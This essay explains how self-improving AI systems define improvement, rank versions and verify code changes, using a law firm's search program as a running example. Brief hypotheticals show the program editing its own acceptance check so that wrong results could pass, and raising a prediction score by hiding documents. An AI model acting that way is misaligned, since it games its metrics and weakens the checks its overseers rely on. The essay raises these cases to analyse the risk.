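# Objectives for AI systems that rewrite their own code: defining improvement, representing purpose and checking changes

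## What does a program need in order to improve itself?

A self-improving program changes its own code, or the stored numbers that govern its behaviour, and works better afterwards. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that programmers write a simple "child" program and educate it, rather than try to write an adult mind. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at designing machines would design an even better one, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The hard part is telling an improvement from a fault before the new code replaces the old. Changing the code is easier, and some computer viruses rewrite themselves as they spread.

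Suppose a law firm lets its document search program edit its own code. The program has an indexing routine that lists the documents containing each word, a cache that stores the answers to recent searches so that repeated searches take almost no time, and a backup routine that copies the index to a second disk every night. The program might pack the index more tightly, keep cached answers for a week rather than an hour, or delete the backup routine, which uses processor time every night and has never changed a search result because no disk has failed yet. Any engineer would refuse the deletion because the backup would preserve the index if the first disk failed, but that reason appears nowhere in the code.

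### Modifying, improving, and improving at improving

Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, goals or parameters, which are the numbers a learning system adjusts in training, such as the connection weights of a neural network. The change need not be an improvement, so the search program modifies itself even if it only renames its variables. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system better at its job, as when the search program builds a faster index. Recursive self-improvement also makes the system better at finding the next improvement. This happens if the search program rewrites the part of itself that produces rewrites, and good rewrites then come more often.

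Roman Yampolskiy's *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015) sets out these three levels, but reserves "self-modification" for changes that bring no improvement, such as when a program scrambles its own code to hide from virus scanners without changing the underlying algorithm. His middle level includes genetic algorithms, which breed variants of a program's settings and test them against a fixed measure of fitness. Gains at this level shrink quickly. He gives the example of a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own source code. Using illustrative figures rather than measurements, he suggests that the first pass might gain 20% and the second 3%, with gains stopping a few passes later. They stop because each pass makes the compiler faster without giving it new optimization techniques, and once it has applied all the techniques it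 has to itself, they can't speed it up any further.

Only a system at the top level can repeatedly replace its algorithm with a different one, each version better than the last at optimising its successors. Engineering a faster kind of memory would count as improvement at this level, but buying more memory would not, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no such system that worked.

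Whether a recursively self-improving system exists now depends partly on the definition. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, still call recursive self-improvement "currently theoretical". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, restate Yampolskiy's levels and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. By the survey's reading, many current systems fail this test because the outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely fixed. A coding agent (a language model equipped to read, write and run code) is harder to classify when it edits the program it uses to make edits.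 For Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, the answer depends on whether the edits affect the agent's later update procedures, so a higher benchmark score would not settle it.

The meaning of "self" has also broadened. Yampolskiy classed the work of teams of people and programs that build better programs as "indirect" recursive improvement, but hesitated to call it self-improvement while the people themselves stayed unchanged. More recent papers use the word more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, for AI that speeds up the research that produces better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the improvement loop to run through agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, even if no single program rewrites itself. It adds that AI doing a growing share of the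 work does not show that the process sustains itself.

### Propose, evaluate, accept, run

At every level the procedure is much the same. Gong and colleagues write *Sₜ* for the state of the system at round *t*. An updater draws up a set of candidate changes from that state and from whatever experience the system has gathered. An evaluator guides the choice of one candidate, *Δₜ*, and the system commits it:

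*Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ)*

where *F* is the operation that applies the change.

A round in the search program might start when the program finds from its log that searches for common surnames take longest. It drafts three rewrites of the indexing routine, runs each on a thousand stored searches and times them. The acceptance check (also called a gate, a certifier or a verifier in papers) is the procedure that decides whether the program adopts a rewrite. To pass in this example, a rewrite must be no slower than the current version and return the same documents. One rewrite passes, the program restarts with the new index, and this new version, called the successor, drafts the next round of rewrites.

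As Gong and colleagues point out, the scheme does not assume that an accepted change is an improvement. It is a change that passed. How much a pass is worth depends entirely on the check, and for a long time the check was a person. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, stored its own rules of thumb as pieces of code that it could alter and test. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, report that its practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. (The criticism dates from 1987 and comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the field who is also one of the survey's authors.)

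Systems also differ in how much of themselves they may edit. According to Weston and Foerster, a model in ordinary training changes only its parameters, while people set the training data, the objective, the architecture and the code. A recursively self-improving system can change all five. More limited systems that learn to grade their own output can already change the objective. Yampolskiy left open whether some parts of a self-improving program, such as its encoded goals and its verification module, must stay unchanged from one generation to the next.

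Suppose the search program can edit its own acceptance check, and it proposes to drop the requirement that a rewrite return the same documents. The existing check would accept this change because it doesn't slow any search or alter any results. Every later rewrite would then be tested only for speed, so one that returned different documents could pass.

### Objectives and their stand-ins

Several terms for what a program should achieve have different meanings, although they sound interchangeable in ordinary speech. In the last two rows, an "agent" is a system that chooses among actions.

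| Term | Meaning | In the search program |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it | Lawyers find the documents they need, this year and in ten years |
| Metric | A procedure that someone can run and that returns a number for a version of the program | Average time to answer a thousand stored searches |
| Specification | A precise statement of what a program must do, which a version either meets or fails | A search for a word returns every document that contains it, and no others |
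| Proxy | A metric that stands in for an objective nobody can measure directly | The share of searches after which the lawyer opens one of the top three results |
| Utility function | A function that gives each possible outcome or history a number for how much the agent prefers it | 100 for a year of fast, complete searches; 0 for a year in which the index is lost |
| Expected utility | The average utility of an option's outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks them | 95 for running a year without backups, on the figures below |

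A metric is a number that someone can measure now for a given version of the program. A utility function assigns numbers to possible outcomes, most of which will never happen. Expected utility connects the two by turning the values of those outcomes into a value for the current choice.

Invented figures can show how an agent would use expected utility to decide whether to delete the backup routine. Suppose the agent estimates a 5% chance of a disk failure this year. Without backups, the year has a utility of 100 if the disk survives and 0 if it fails, so the expected utility is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95. With backups, the program runs slightly slower, but the firm can restore the index after a failure, so the utility is 98 either way. The agent should therefore keep the backup routine. Deleting it would improve the score on the timing metric, because the program runs faster without it, and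 the specification in the table does not distinguish between the two versions while the disk works.

The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. If the agent put the chance of a disk failure at 1%, the version without backups would come out at 99 and the agent would delete the backup routine. The break-even point is a 2% chance of failure. The program couldn't find the chance of failure or the value of a lost index in its own source code.

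### Why the matter is practical now

Self-improvement was a topic for theorists for decades, but it has become an engineering matter because language models now write much of the software that produces and surrounds language models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes about 90% of its own code.

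Anthropic has since reported a higher company-wide figure. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. These are Anthropic's own numbers about a product it sells. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" and that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The June figure counted lines of code merged to production, so the two percentages may not measure the same thing, and I would not infer a ten-point rise from them.

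The same reports show how lines of code can mislead as a proxy for productivity. Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It cautioned that lines of code measure quantity over quality, so the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For the following quarter, the filing gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 volume. The two figures may have been counted differently, since one is for a typical engineer and the other is an average. Even so, few people would conclude that Anthropic's engineers became five times as productive in one quarter.

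The loop already works very well when people fix the target beforehand. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Speed is the metric, and the checks are a partial specification. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real-world training speedups, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing models on the same task is more informative.

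Anthropic still finds that its models lag well behind skilled people in choosing goals. It also names human code review as a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service, which makes it a useful but incomplete acceptance check.

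The law firm would face the same gaps if it removed its engineers from the process, and it would have to settle three things first.

- What makes one version of the program better than another? Speed alone favours the version without backups. Perhaps a longer list of metrics would do, or perhaps the firm needs only a better-than relation, a rule that says which of two versions is preferable without giving either a number.
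- How could the program know what a routine is for? The purpose of the index shows up in every search. The purpose of the backup routine shows up only in a disaster, and a program that learns from its own logs may never have seen one.
- How could the program check a rewrite before running it? A thousand stored searches test a thousand cases. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design of 2003, would demand a mathematical proof that the rewrite raises expected utility, which presupposes that someone has written the utility function down.

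## Can "better" be defined without a metric?

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, proposed that readers rebuild EURISKO, Lenat's program that altered its own rules of thumb. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, warned that self-modification by throwing together whatever works would end in catastrophe if anyone took it far enough. He wrote that safe self-modification needs a precise theory of the intelligence that does the modifying. A user called rwallace replied that the danger was imaginary because recursive self-improvement was itself imaginary.

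The main reason rwallace gave was that whether a change is an improvement depends on the world as well as on the program. A program that examined only its own code could therefore find an improvement by chance and be unable to distinguish it from a bug. The law firm's search program shows why this is plausible. Deleting the backup routine is a fault on a server with a single disk, but if the data centre already copies every disk each hour, the same change to the same code saves processor time and does almost no harm.

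### What the replies establish

One commenter objected that a program can evaluate its own work on some goals. If the goal is to predict future input from past input, the program can make a prediction, wait for the input and count its errors. No person has to judge the results, even though the goal concerns the world. This counterexample is enough to refute rwallace's claim that the approach could not work even in principle. Developers now start training language models with a similar goal, predicting the next piece of text, and the training program uses the prediction error to determine which way to adjust the parameters.

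Prediction doesn't cover everything the search program needs, though. The commenter described trade-offs between time, memory and accuracy, and a version that gains accuracy by doubling its memory use is better only if the added accuracy matters more than the extra memory. The program could also get better at prediction without serving the firm's objective. If the firm scored it on how well it predicts which result a lawyer will open, it could raise its score by listing one familiar document and hiding the rest, since a lawyer with one choice is easy to predict.

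Another commenter argued that real environments are a small and very regular part of all possible environments, so success on a few tasks correlates with success on the tasks a system is likely to meet later. If so, the firm doesn't need a full definition of "better", because results on a thousand stored searches would indicate results on the next million. This is a reasonable assumption for the indexing routine, since next month's searches will resemble last month's, but a poor one for the backup routine, because none of the stored searches involves a disk failure.

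The same commenter offered EURISKO as a program that had measured its own success, if only intermittently. rwallace replied that its important discoveries came in Traveller, a war game whose rules Lenat had coded into the program. EURISKO could score a strategy there without using anything outside itself, so the result provides little evidence about less well-defined domains. Lenat's *EURISKO* gives some further reason not to assume that success in one field will carry over to another. He attributed the eventual failure of AM, his earlier discovery program, to its apparent inability to find powerful new rules of thumb for the fields it opened up.

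In 2009, nobody could check much of this because Lenat had not released EURISKO's source code. According to a later comment under *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, the code for AM, and possibly for EURISKO, has been found in public archives.

When pressed to say what would count as self-improvement, rwallace asked for a substantial body of nontrivial code, developed automatically and useful outside games. Coding agents have arguably met that standard, since Claude Code reportedly writes about 90% of its own code. But the original dispute remains unsettled, because people still choose many of the goals and review much of the code.

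The broadest reply was that if people can tell a bug from an improvement, some algorithm can too. This assumes only that a computer could in principle carry out whatever process people use. But the program doesn't necessarily have that algorithm, and the algorithm would need the same inputs people have. An engineer who refuses to delete the backup routine knows that disks fail, knows how losing the index would affect the lawyers and can phone them to ask. The argument also doesn't help where people cannot tell either. If two partners at the firm disagree about whether a change made the program better, there is no shared judgement for the algorithm to reproduce.

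rwallace accepted that people can tell, but pointed out that they don't do it by "pure armchair thought", which was what rwallace took recursive self-improvement to require. A defender answered that an AI may learn from its environment too. Another participant added that a tester who has seen something work fifteen times expects it to work again because the tests have sharpened a model, and that a model can also make predictions about a case nobody has tried. The search program could use published failure rates to value its backups before any of its own disks had failed.

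By this stage the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. rwallace was right that source code alone does not settle what counts as an improvement, but the defenders correctly replied that a program can use other information too. They still disagreed about how much a program could learn. rwallace argued that whether a user interface is intuitive, for example, depends on people outside the program. Neither side said what form the program's knowledge should take, including whether it had to be a number.

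### Three versions of the search program

A program needs at least a better-than relation to decide whether to replace one version with another. An engineer who picks the better of two drafts uses such a relation without scoring either one.

Suppose the firm's only goals are to reduce the average time per search and the memory the program uses. Version A takes 100 milliseconds (ms) and 2 gigabytes (GB), version B takes 80 ms and 3 GB, and version C takes 90 ms and 2 GB. C is better than A because it is faster and uses no more memory. B and C are incomparable because B is 10 ms faster, C uses 1 GB less, and the firm hasn't specified which difference matters more. A and B are incomparable for the same reason.

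Incomparable versions are not tied. If B and C were equally good, any small improvement to C would make it better than B. But if the program makes C 1 ms faster, the new version, at 89 ms and 2 GB, is better than C and still neither better nor worse than B.

An order with gaps of this kind is a partial order. It is transitive, so if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, then *x* is better than *z*. It is also incomplete, because some pairs of versions are neither ranked one above the other nor equally good.

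A program can improve itself under a partial order. Its acceptance check could accept only rewrites that are no worse on either count and better on at least one. Starting from A, the program would move to C and never get worse by the firm's standards. It would then reject B for as long as it ran C, even if the firm would gladly have paid for the extra memory, and it would have rejected C if it had started from B.

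The check gets stricter as the list of criteria grows. If a rewrite had an even chance of doing better on each criterion, independently of the others, it would pass a check with two criteria a quarter of the time and one with ten criteria about once in a thousand times. Real criteria are not independent, but engineers who insist that nothing gets worse will still reject most useful changes.

The firm can rank versions that differ in both time and memory by converting memory into time. A version's score is its time in milliseconds plus *p* for each gigabyte it uses, where *p* is the number of milliseconds the firm would give up to save 1 GB. The version with the lowest score is best.

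| Version | Time | Memory | Cost if 1 GB is worth 5 ms | Cost if 1 GB is worth 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 ms | 2 GB | 110 | 140 |
| B | 80 ms | 3 GB | 95 | 140 |
| C | 90 ms | 2 GB | 100 | 130 |

B is best at the lower exchange rate and C at the higher one. They tie when 1 GB is worth 10 ms. C beats A at every rate, and already did before the firm set one, so the rate only affects comparisons that the partial order left open.

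How many milliseconds a gigabyte is worth depends on the firm and its server, which illustrates rwallace's point. If half the server's memory sits idle, using an extra gigabyte matters very little. If the program already fills the memory, an extra gigabyte may crash it, and no fixed exchange rate describes that situation well. The firm may also know the rate only roughly. If it is sure that a gigabyte is worth between 12 and 20 ms, it can choose C without an exact figure. If it knows only that the value lies between 5 and 20 ms, B and C remain incomparable, and the program should ask someone or leave things as they are.

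### How a cycle keeps a program rewriting itself

A cyclic relation can prevent a program from ever stopping, whereas gaps make it stop early. A relation is cyclic if it ranks one version above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. An acceptance check that looks sensible can produce such a ranking unintentionally.

Suppose the firm also counts the time it takes to rebuild the index, and the check accepts any rewrite that does better on at least two of the three measures.

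| Version | Time per search | Memory | Time to rebuild the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80 ms | 4 GB | 20 minutes |
| E | 90 ms | 2 GB | 30 minutes |
| F | 100 ms | 3 GB | 10 minutes |

A program running F would accept E, which is faster and uses less memory. It would then accept D, which is faster than E and rebuilds its index in less time. From D it would accept F, which uses less memory and rebuilds in even less time. The program is then back to the code it started with, although every rewrite passed the check. If each change of version requires a rebuild, each cycle also takes an hour of rebuilding. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century, where a majority can prefer the first candidate to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

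Tolerating small losses can also lead to a cycle, even with only two measures. For example, a check might accept a rewrite if it is at least 5 ms faster, or if it saves memory and is less than 5 ms slower. A version at 84 ms and 2.9 GB could then replace one at 80 ms and 3 GB, and a version at 88 ms and 2.8 GB could replace that. The check would now accept the original again, because it is 8 ms faster than the current version. It is reasonable to ignore tiny slowdowns, because timings vary from run to run, but engineers should compare each rewrite with a fixed baseline as well as with the version it replaces.

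Philosophers and economists use a similar story, the money pump, to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. A trader charges a customer a small fee for each swap in the cycle, and the customer ends up with the original item and less money. One answer is that a customer who remembered the earlier swaps would recognize the scheme. The search program could likewise keep a record and refuse to return to any version it had replaced. That stops the loop, but the final version then depends on the starting one. A program that began with F would finish on D, while one that began with E would finish on F. In both cases, the program would have discarded a version that ranks above the final one by its own check.

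A fixed numerical score rules out cycles, since a number that rises at every step cannot return to its starting value. The stricter rule that a rewrite must be no worse on any measure also rules them out. To avoid endless rewriting, a program needs a better-than relation without cycles. The relation need not be complete if the firm accepts that the program may stop at a version that some unexamined trade-off might have improved.

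### When comparisons yield a number

A function *u* represents a ranking if it gives *x* a higher number than *y* exactly when *x* is better than *y*. If a ranking of a finite set of versions is complete and transitive, we can construct such a function by letting *u*(*x*) be the number of versions that *x* beats. With memory at 5 ms per gigabyte, B beats two versions, C beats one and A beats none, so *u*(B) = 2, *u*(C) = 1 and *u*(A) = 0.

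The result also holds for the infinite set of all possible programs. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so the programs can in principle be put in a list. Suppose the first program on the list has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and *u*(*x*) is the total weight of the programs that *x* beats. If *x* is better than *y*, then *x* beats *y* and everything that *y* beats, so *u*(*x*) is higher than *u*(*y*).

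These numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. The scores 2, 1 and 0 could become 100, 3 and −7 without changing the ranking, so they don't show that B is better than C by as much as C is better than A. The firm also can't use them as a working metric, because to compute them it would already have to know how every version compares with every other.

A cyclic relation has no representation, because *u*(D) would have to exceed *u*(E), *u*(E) exceed *u*(F), and *u*(F) exceed *u*(D). A single number can respect every comparison in a partial order, but only by adding comparisons that aren't in it, as the memory price did for B and C. Several numbers side by side, such as time and memory, can represent the order without adding any.

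So "better" can be defined without a metric. If the firm can rank every pair of versions consistently, its judgements already imply a score for each version. If it cannot, any single score will include decisions that the firm has not made. A metric is still useful in practice because a program can use it to compare thousands of versions without asking anyone. It can also distinguish a large gain from a small one, if the firm has chosen a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful.

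### Rewrites as gambles

A program rarely knows exactly what a rewrite will do, and ranking the possible outcomes is not enough to choose between risks. In the earlier backup example, the program kept its backup routine because a year with backups was worth 98 and running without them was worth only 95. If a year with backups were worth 50 instead, it would still rank between a fast year and a lost index, but the program would delete the routine because 50 is less than 95.

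Numbers that can support such a decision have to come from comparisons between gambles, which is where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The usual modern form of their theorem has four axioms.

- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers one gamble to a second and the second to a third, it prefers the first to the third.
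- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, then some gamble between *X* and *Z* is exactly as good to it as *Y*.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, it still prefers *X* when both options carry the same chance of some third outcome *Z* instead.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks gambles as if by their expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units. Ratios of utility differences are therefore meaningful, unlike in the ordinal case.

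The firm could find its own utility for a year with backups by comparing that year with a gamble between a fast year and a lost index. Suppose it gives the fast year a utility of 100 and the lost index 0. If it is indifferent between the year with backups and a gamble with a 98% chance of the fast year, the year with backups has a utility of 98. The firm can find this number by saying which risks it would take, without measuring utility separately.

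Two objections to the axioms matter for self-modification. The first is that some attitudes violate continuity. A partner who would accept no chance of losing the index in exchange for speed has such an attitude, and no ordinary utility function represents it. Few people hold to it in practice, because building any index carries some risk of losing it. The second objection is to completeness, which Robert Aumann, an economist and mathematician, argued in 1962 was the most questionable of the axioms, because a person may be unable to compare two complicated gambles. Later work showed that, without completeness, a set of utility functions can represent an agent's preferences in place of a single function. The agent prefers one gamble to another when every function in the set ranks it higher, and otherwise leaves the question open. A cautious acceptance check could work the same way.

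The four axioms require only consistency. A program that favored fast searches and gave no weight to the index could satisfy them all while deleting every backup.

### Searching without an objective

So far the program has compared each rewrite with some idea of what the firm wants. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two researchers in evolutionary computation, questioned whether an objective should guide a search at all. They introduced novelty search in 2008 and described it most fully in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

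Their main test used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred variants of the network. In the conventional version, the algorithm favoured robots that finished close to the exit. In novelty search, it ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished somewhere unusual. It calculated the novelty of a robot *x* as the average distance from its final position to the *k* nearest final positions of other robots, both current ones and earlier ones stored in an archive:

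*ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + … + d(x, μₖ)]*

where *μ₁* to *μₖ* are the nearest neighbours and *d* is the distance between two final positions.

In 39 of 40 runs on the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a robot that reached the exit. The conventional search, which scored robots by their distance from the exit, succeeded in 3 of 40, no better than random selection, which succeeded in 4. The maze had dead ends close to the exit, and robots that drove into them scored well without progressing along the route. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. On the easier maze both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the conventional search needed about 56,000.

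Objectives for software can be deceptive in the same way. A new index format might make searches slower until the program has also rewritten the code that reads it. A check that requires every step to be faster would reject the format, so the program would never reach the better design that depends on it. If the program instead archived unusual versions even when they were slower, without running them for the firm, it could return to the new format later.

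However, novelty is itself a metric. Lehman and Stanley had to choose which part of a robot's behaviour to measure, and they chose its final position. In a maze, that choice ties novelty closely to the task, because a robot that keeps finishing in new places must eventually find its way around the walls. When they removed part of the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering into empty space, and novelty search rarely found the exit. The search program's behaviour is even less constrained. One version could return no documents, another every document and a third the documents in reverse alphabetical order, and all three would be novel.

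The researchers still needed an objective to recognise success, and counted a run as solved when a robot reached the exit. But they no longer used that objective to choose which robots to breed. In the self-modification loop, novelty search changes how a system proposes versions but does not specify how it should decide whether to accept one.

Stanley and Lehman could fairly reply that recognising something useful is easier than describing it beforehand. Their favourite example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred variations on them. Stanley found a picture of a car among the descendants of what had looked like an alien's face, though nobody breeding the faces had been aiming for a car. He noticed it without a metric for "car", but he still had to prefer it to the other pictures on the screen.

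Later methods reintroduced judgements of quality. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, sorts candidates by type of behaviour and keeps the highest-scoring one of each type. POET, a 2019 system from a team that included Lehman and Stanley, creates obstacle courses along with simulated walkers to cross them, and discards courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers. OMNI (2023), from several of the same researchers, uses a language model to judge which new tasks are interesting, on the grounds that the model has learned from human writing what people find interesting. For the law firm, any of these could fill an archive with promising versions of the search program, but someone would still have to decide which one the lawyers use.

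## What can a formal specification settle, and what does it leave out?

For some parts of the search program, such as the indexing routine, the firm can specify exactly what the code must return and accept any version that returns it, without scoring or ranking the versions.

### What the index must return

Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, introduced the usual notation in 1969. A Hoare triple has three parts:

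*{P} C {Q}*

*P* is the precondition, a statement about the inputs and the state of the machine before the program *C* runs. *Q* is the postcondition, a statement about the state afterwards, including the result. The triple is true if, whenever *P* holds at the start and *C* finishes, *Q* holds at the end. It is also true if *C* never finishes, so engineers usually want a second proof that *C* stops.

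For the index, let *D* be the firm's stored documents, *w* the word a lawyer types and *R* the set of documents the routine returns.

- **Precondition:** *w* is a word of at least one letter.
- **Postcondition:** a document is in *R* if and only if it is in *D* and contains *w*.

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for machine-checked code, contrasts a specification with a unit test, which checks one value, such as whether *f*(3) equals 5. The firm's thousand stored searches are tests of this kind, while the postcondition covers every word anyone could type.

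A slow routine that meets the specification reads the documents one at a time and adds each one that contains *w* to *R*. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here, the invariant is that after *i* documents, *R* holds exactly the documents among the first *i* that contain *w*. This is true at the start, when *i* is 0 and *R* is empty, and each pass keeps it true. After the last document, the invariant is the same as the postcondition.

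A fast routine looks *w* up in a table that lists the documents containing each word. If the table is correct, the postcondition follows immediately, so most of the proof concerns the code that updates the table when a lawyer adds or deletes a document.

The firm can swap the slow routine for the fast one if the rest of the program relies only on the postcondition. Neither proof includes anything about lawyers, court deadlines or why anyone searches. A program could make this replacement, and many later ones, without representing what the index is for.

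The new routine may also do more than the old specification required. One specification refines another if it allows at least the same inputs and guarantees at least as much about the result. "Return exactly the documents that contain *w*, newest first" refines the original. Refinement is transitive, so a program that meets the last of a thousand successive refinements also meets the first specification. The timing check that tolerated slowdowns of under 5 ms was not transitive, so small slowdowns could add up.

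A behaviour-preserving rewrite is stricter than one that only has to meet a specification, because the new code must give the same output as the old for every input. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, aim for this when they optimise a program. The difference matters if the display code assumes that results arrive newest first but the specification doesn't require that order. A routine that returns them alphabetically would meet the specification and still break the display.

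### Proofs as replaceable parts

A commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* applied this idea to a whole AI system, using the Curry-Howard correspondence, which treats propositions as types and proofs as programs. A type describes what a piece of code takes in and returns. A proof of "*A* and *B*" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of "if *A*, then *B*" is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*.

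The index fits this scheme because a constructive proof that every word *w* has a set *R* satisfying the postcondition is a function that takes *w* and returns *R*, together with a proof that *R* is correct. Running the proof therefore performs the search. The commenter concluded that an AI made of precise propositions could replace any of its parts with another of an equivalent type and, hardware aside, would have "no need for a constant lower layer of architecture".

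The safety of the replacement depends on how much the type specifies. In most programming languages the index would have the type "takes a word, returns a list of documents", and so would a routine that always returns an empty list. For the argument to hold, the type must include the whole postcondition, which is possible in languages such as Lean, which is also a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs). A checker must also compare the types, and replacing that checker is harder because the old one would have to verify the new one.

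rwallace, who had called recursive self-improvement imaginary, liked this approach and was already working on it. The example rwallace gave was an indexing algorithm: with a formal specification, a program may look for faster versions as long as it can prove that they meet it. rwallace thought practical tools for this could make software engineers much more productive, but that it "can only be part of the story".

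### Time, memory and side effects

The index specification sets no time limit, so the slow routine passes even if a search takes an hour. The specification also doesn't rank the routines that pass, so the program needs another rule to prefer the faster one. A sensible acceptance check would require a proof that the result is correct and then time the candidates. Engineers can include a limit on the number of steps in the specification, but whether a routine meets a limit in milliseconds also depends on the server.

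A routine might return the right documents but overwrite the backup. To rule this out, the specification must list what the routine may change. ACSL, a language for specifying C programs, has a clause for this, and a routine that "assigns nothing" may not alter any existing memory outside itself. VeriFast, a verification tool, requires separate clauses for memory that a program reserves and never releases. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found 58 errors, 3.5% of the total, in which language models had omitted or miswritten these clauses.

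The firm could also specify that if the first disk fails after a completed backup, the program can restore the index as it was on the night of that backup. Deleting the backup routine would then violate the specification. But somebody has to think of disk failure first, and the proof assumes that the second disk survives. The proof also doesn't show whether the protection is worth the processor time.

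### A proof of the wrong thing

Leaving out half of the index specification, or choosing the wrong connective, produces one that looks reasonable and is useless.

| Postcondition | What meets it |
|---|---|
| Every document returned contains the word | A routine that never returns anything |
| Every document that contains the word is among those returned | A routine that always returns the whole archive |
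| A document is returned if and only if it contains the word | Any correct routine, however slow |
| The query is not empty, *and* a document is returned if and only if it contains the query | Nothing, if a lawyer can submit an empty query |

The last row should have used "if the query is not empty, then", because no routine can make the current statement true for an empty query. Conversely, if a mistake in the precondition means that no input satisfies it, every program meets the specification, because the postcondition never has to hold.

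A specification can also be consistent and achievable but still not what the lawyers wanted. For example, the formal definition must specify whether a lease agreement that uses only the plural "leases" contains the word "lease". A proof that the routine follows this definition is no evidence that the definition is right.

An intuitive user interface is one requirement that nobody could come close to specifying formally, rwallace wrote, and a science that could formally specify human psychology would be the key to AI that is provably safe for people. The defender who had noted that an AI may learn from its environment added that acting on the world does not require such a specification, since people killed chimpanzees with stone tools long before they had a concept of psychology.

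The search program could improve its interface without a formal definition of "intuitive". It could show two layouts to new lawyers, count how many find a given document within a minute using each, and keep the layout with the higher count. But the result would be an estimate based on the lawyers it had tested rather than a proof, and the next group might behave differently.

### Machine-checked code from language models

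In 2009 the main obstacle to rwallace's tools was the labour of writing specifications and proofs. Language models now do much of that work. In a task researchers call "vericoding", a model must produce a program and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets a formal specification. People supply the specification in some versions of the task, and the model writes it from an English description in others.

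*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. One asks for a routine that removes the element at position *k* from a list. The precondition is that *k* is a valid position. The postcondition requires that the result is one element shorter, that everything before *k* is unchanged, and that everything after *k* has moved one place to the left. The tests include wrong answers that violate each of these requirements, so they can expose a specification that is too weak. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and sound, complete specifications for 52.3%, but succeeded at only 4.9% of the proofs.

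*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test with 161 problems. A model had to write a specification from the English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. This requirement was meant to stop a model from succeeding with an empty specification. The model then had to write a program and prove that the program met the reference. The best systems completed one of the 161 problems.

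The choice of language makes a large difference to how many tasks a model solves. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 solved 76.4% of tasks adapted from VERINA in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds many proofs automatically, but only 30.7% in Verus, a verifier for Rust code.

Newer models do much better than those tested in 2025. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three coding agents on CLEVER. On the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect, the agent running GPT-5.4 produced a program and a valid proof for 92.3%. When the agents worked from their own specifications, the one running Claude Opus 4.6 completed 96.2% of the feasible problems. The second figure is less reliable because it depends on the agents' judgement of which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's. Under CLEVER's original rules,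 the best total was 59 of 161, compared with a single success in the original results. Part of that gain comes from better tools and more time per problem.

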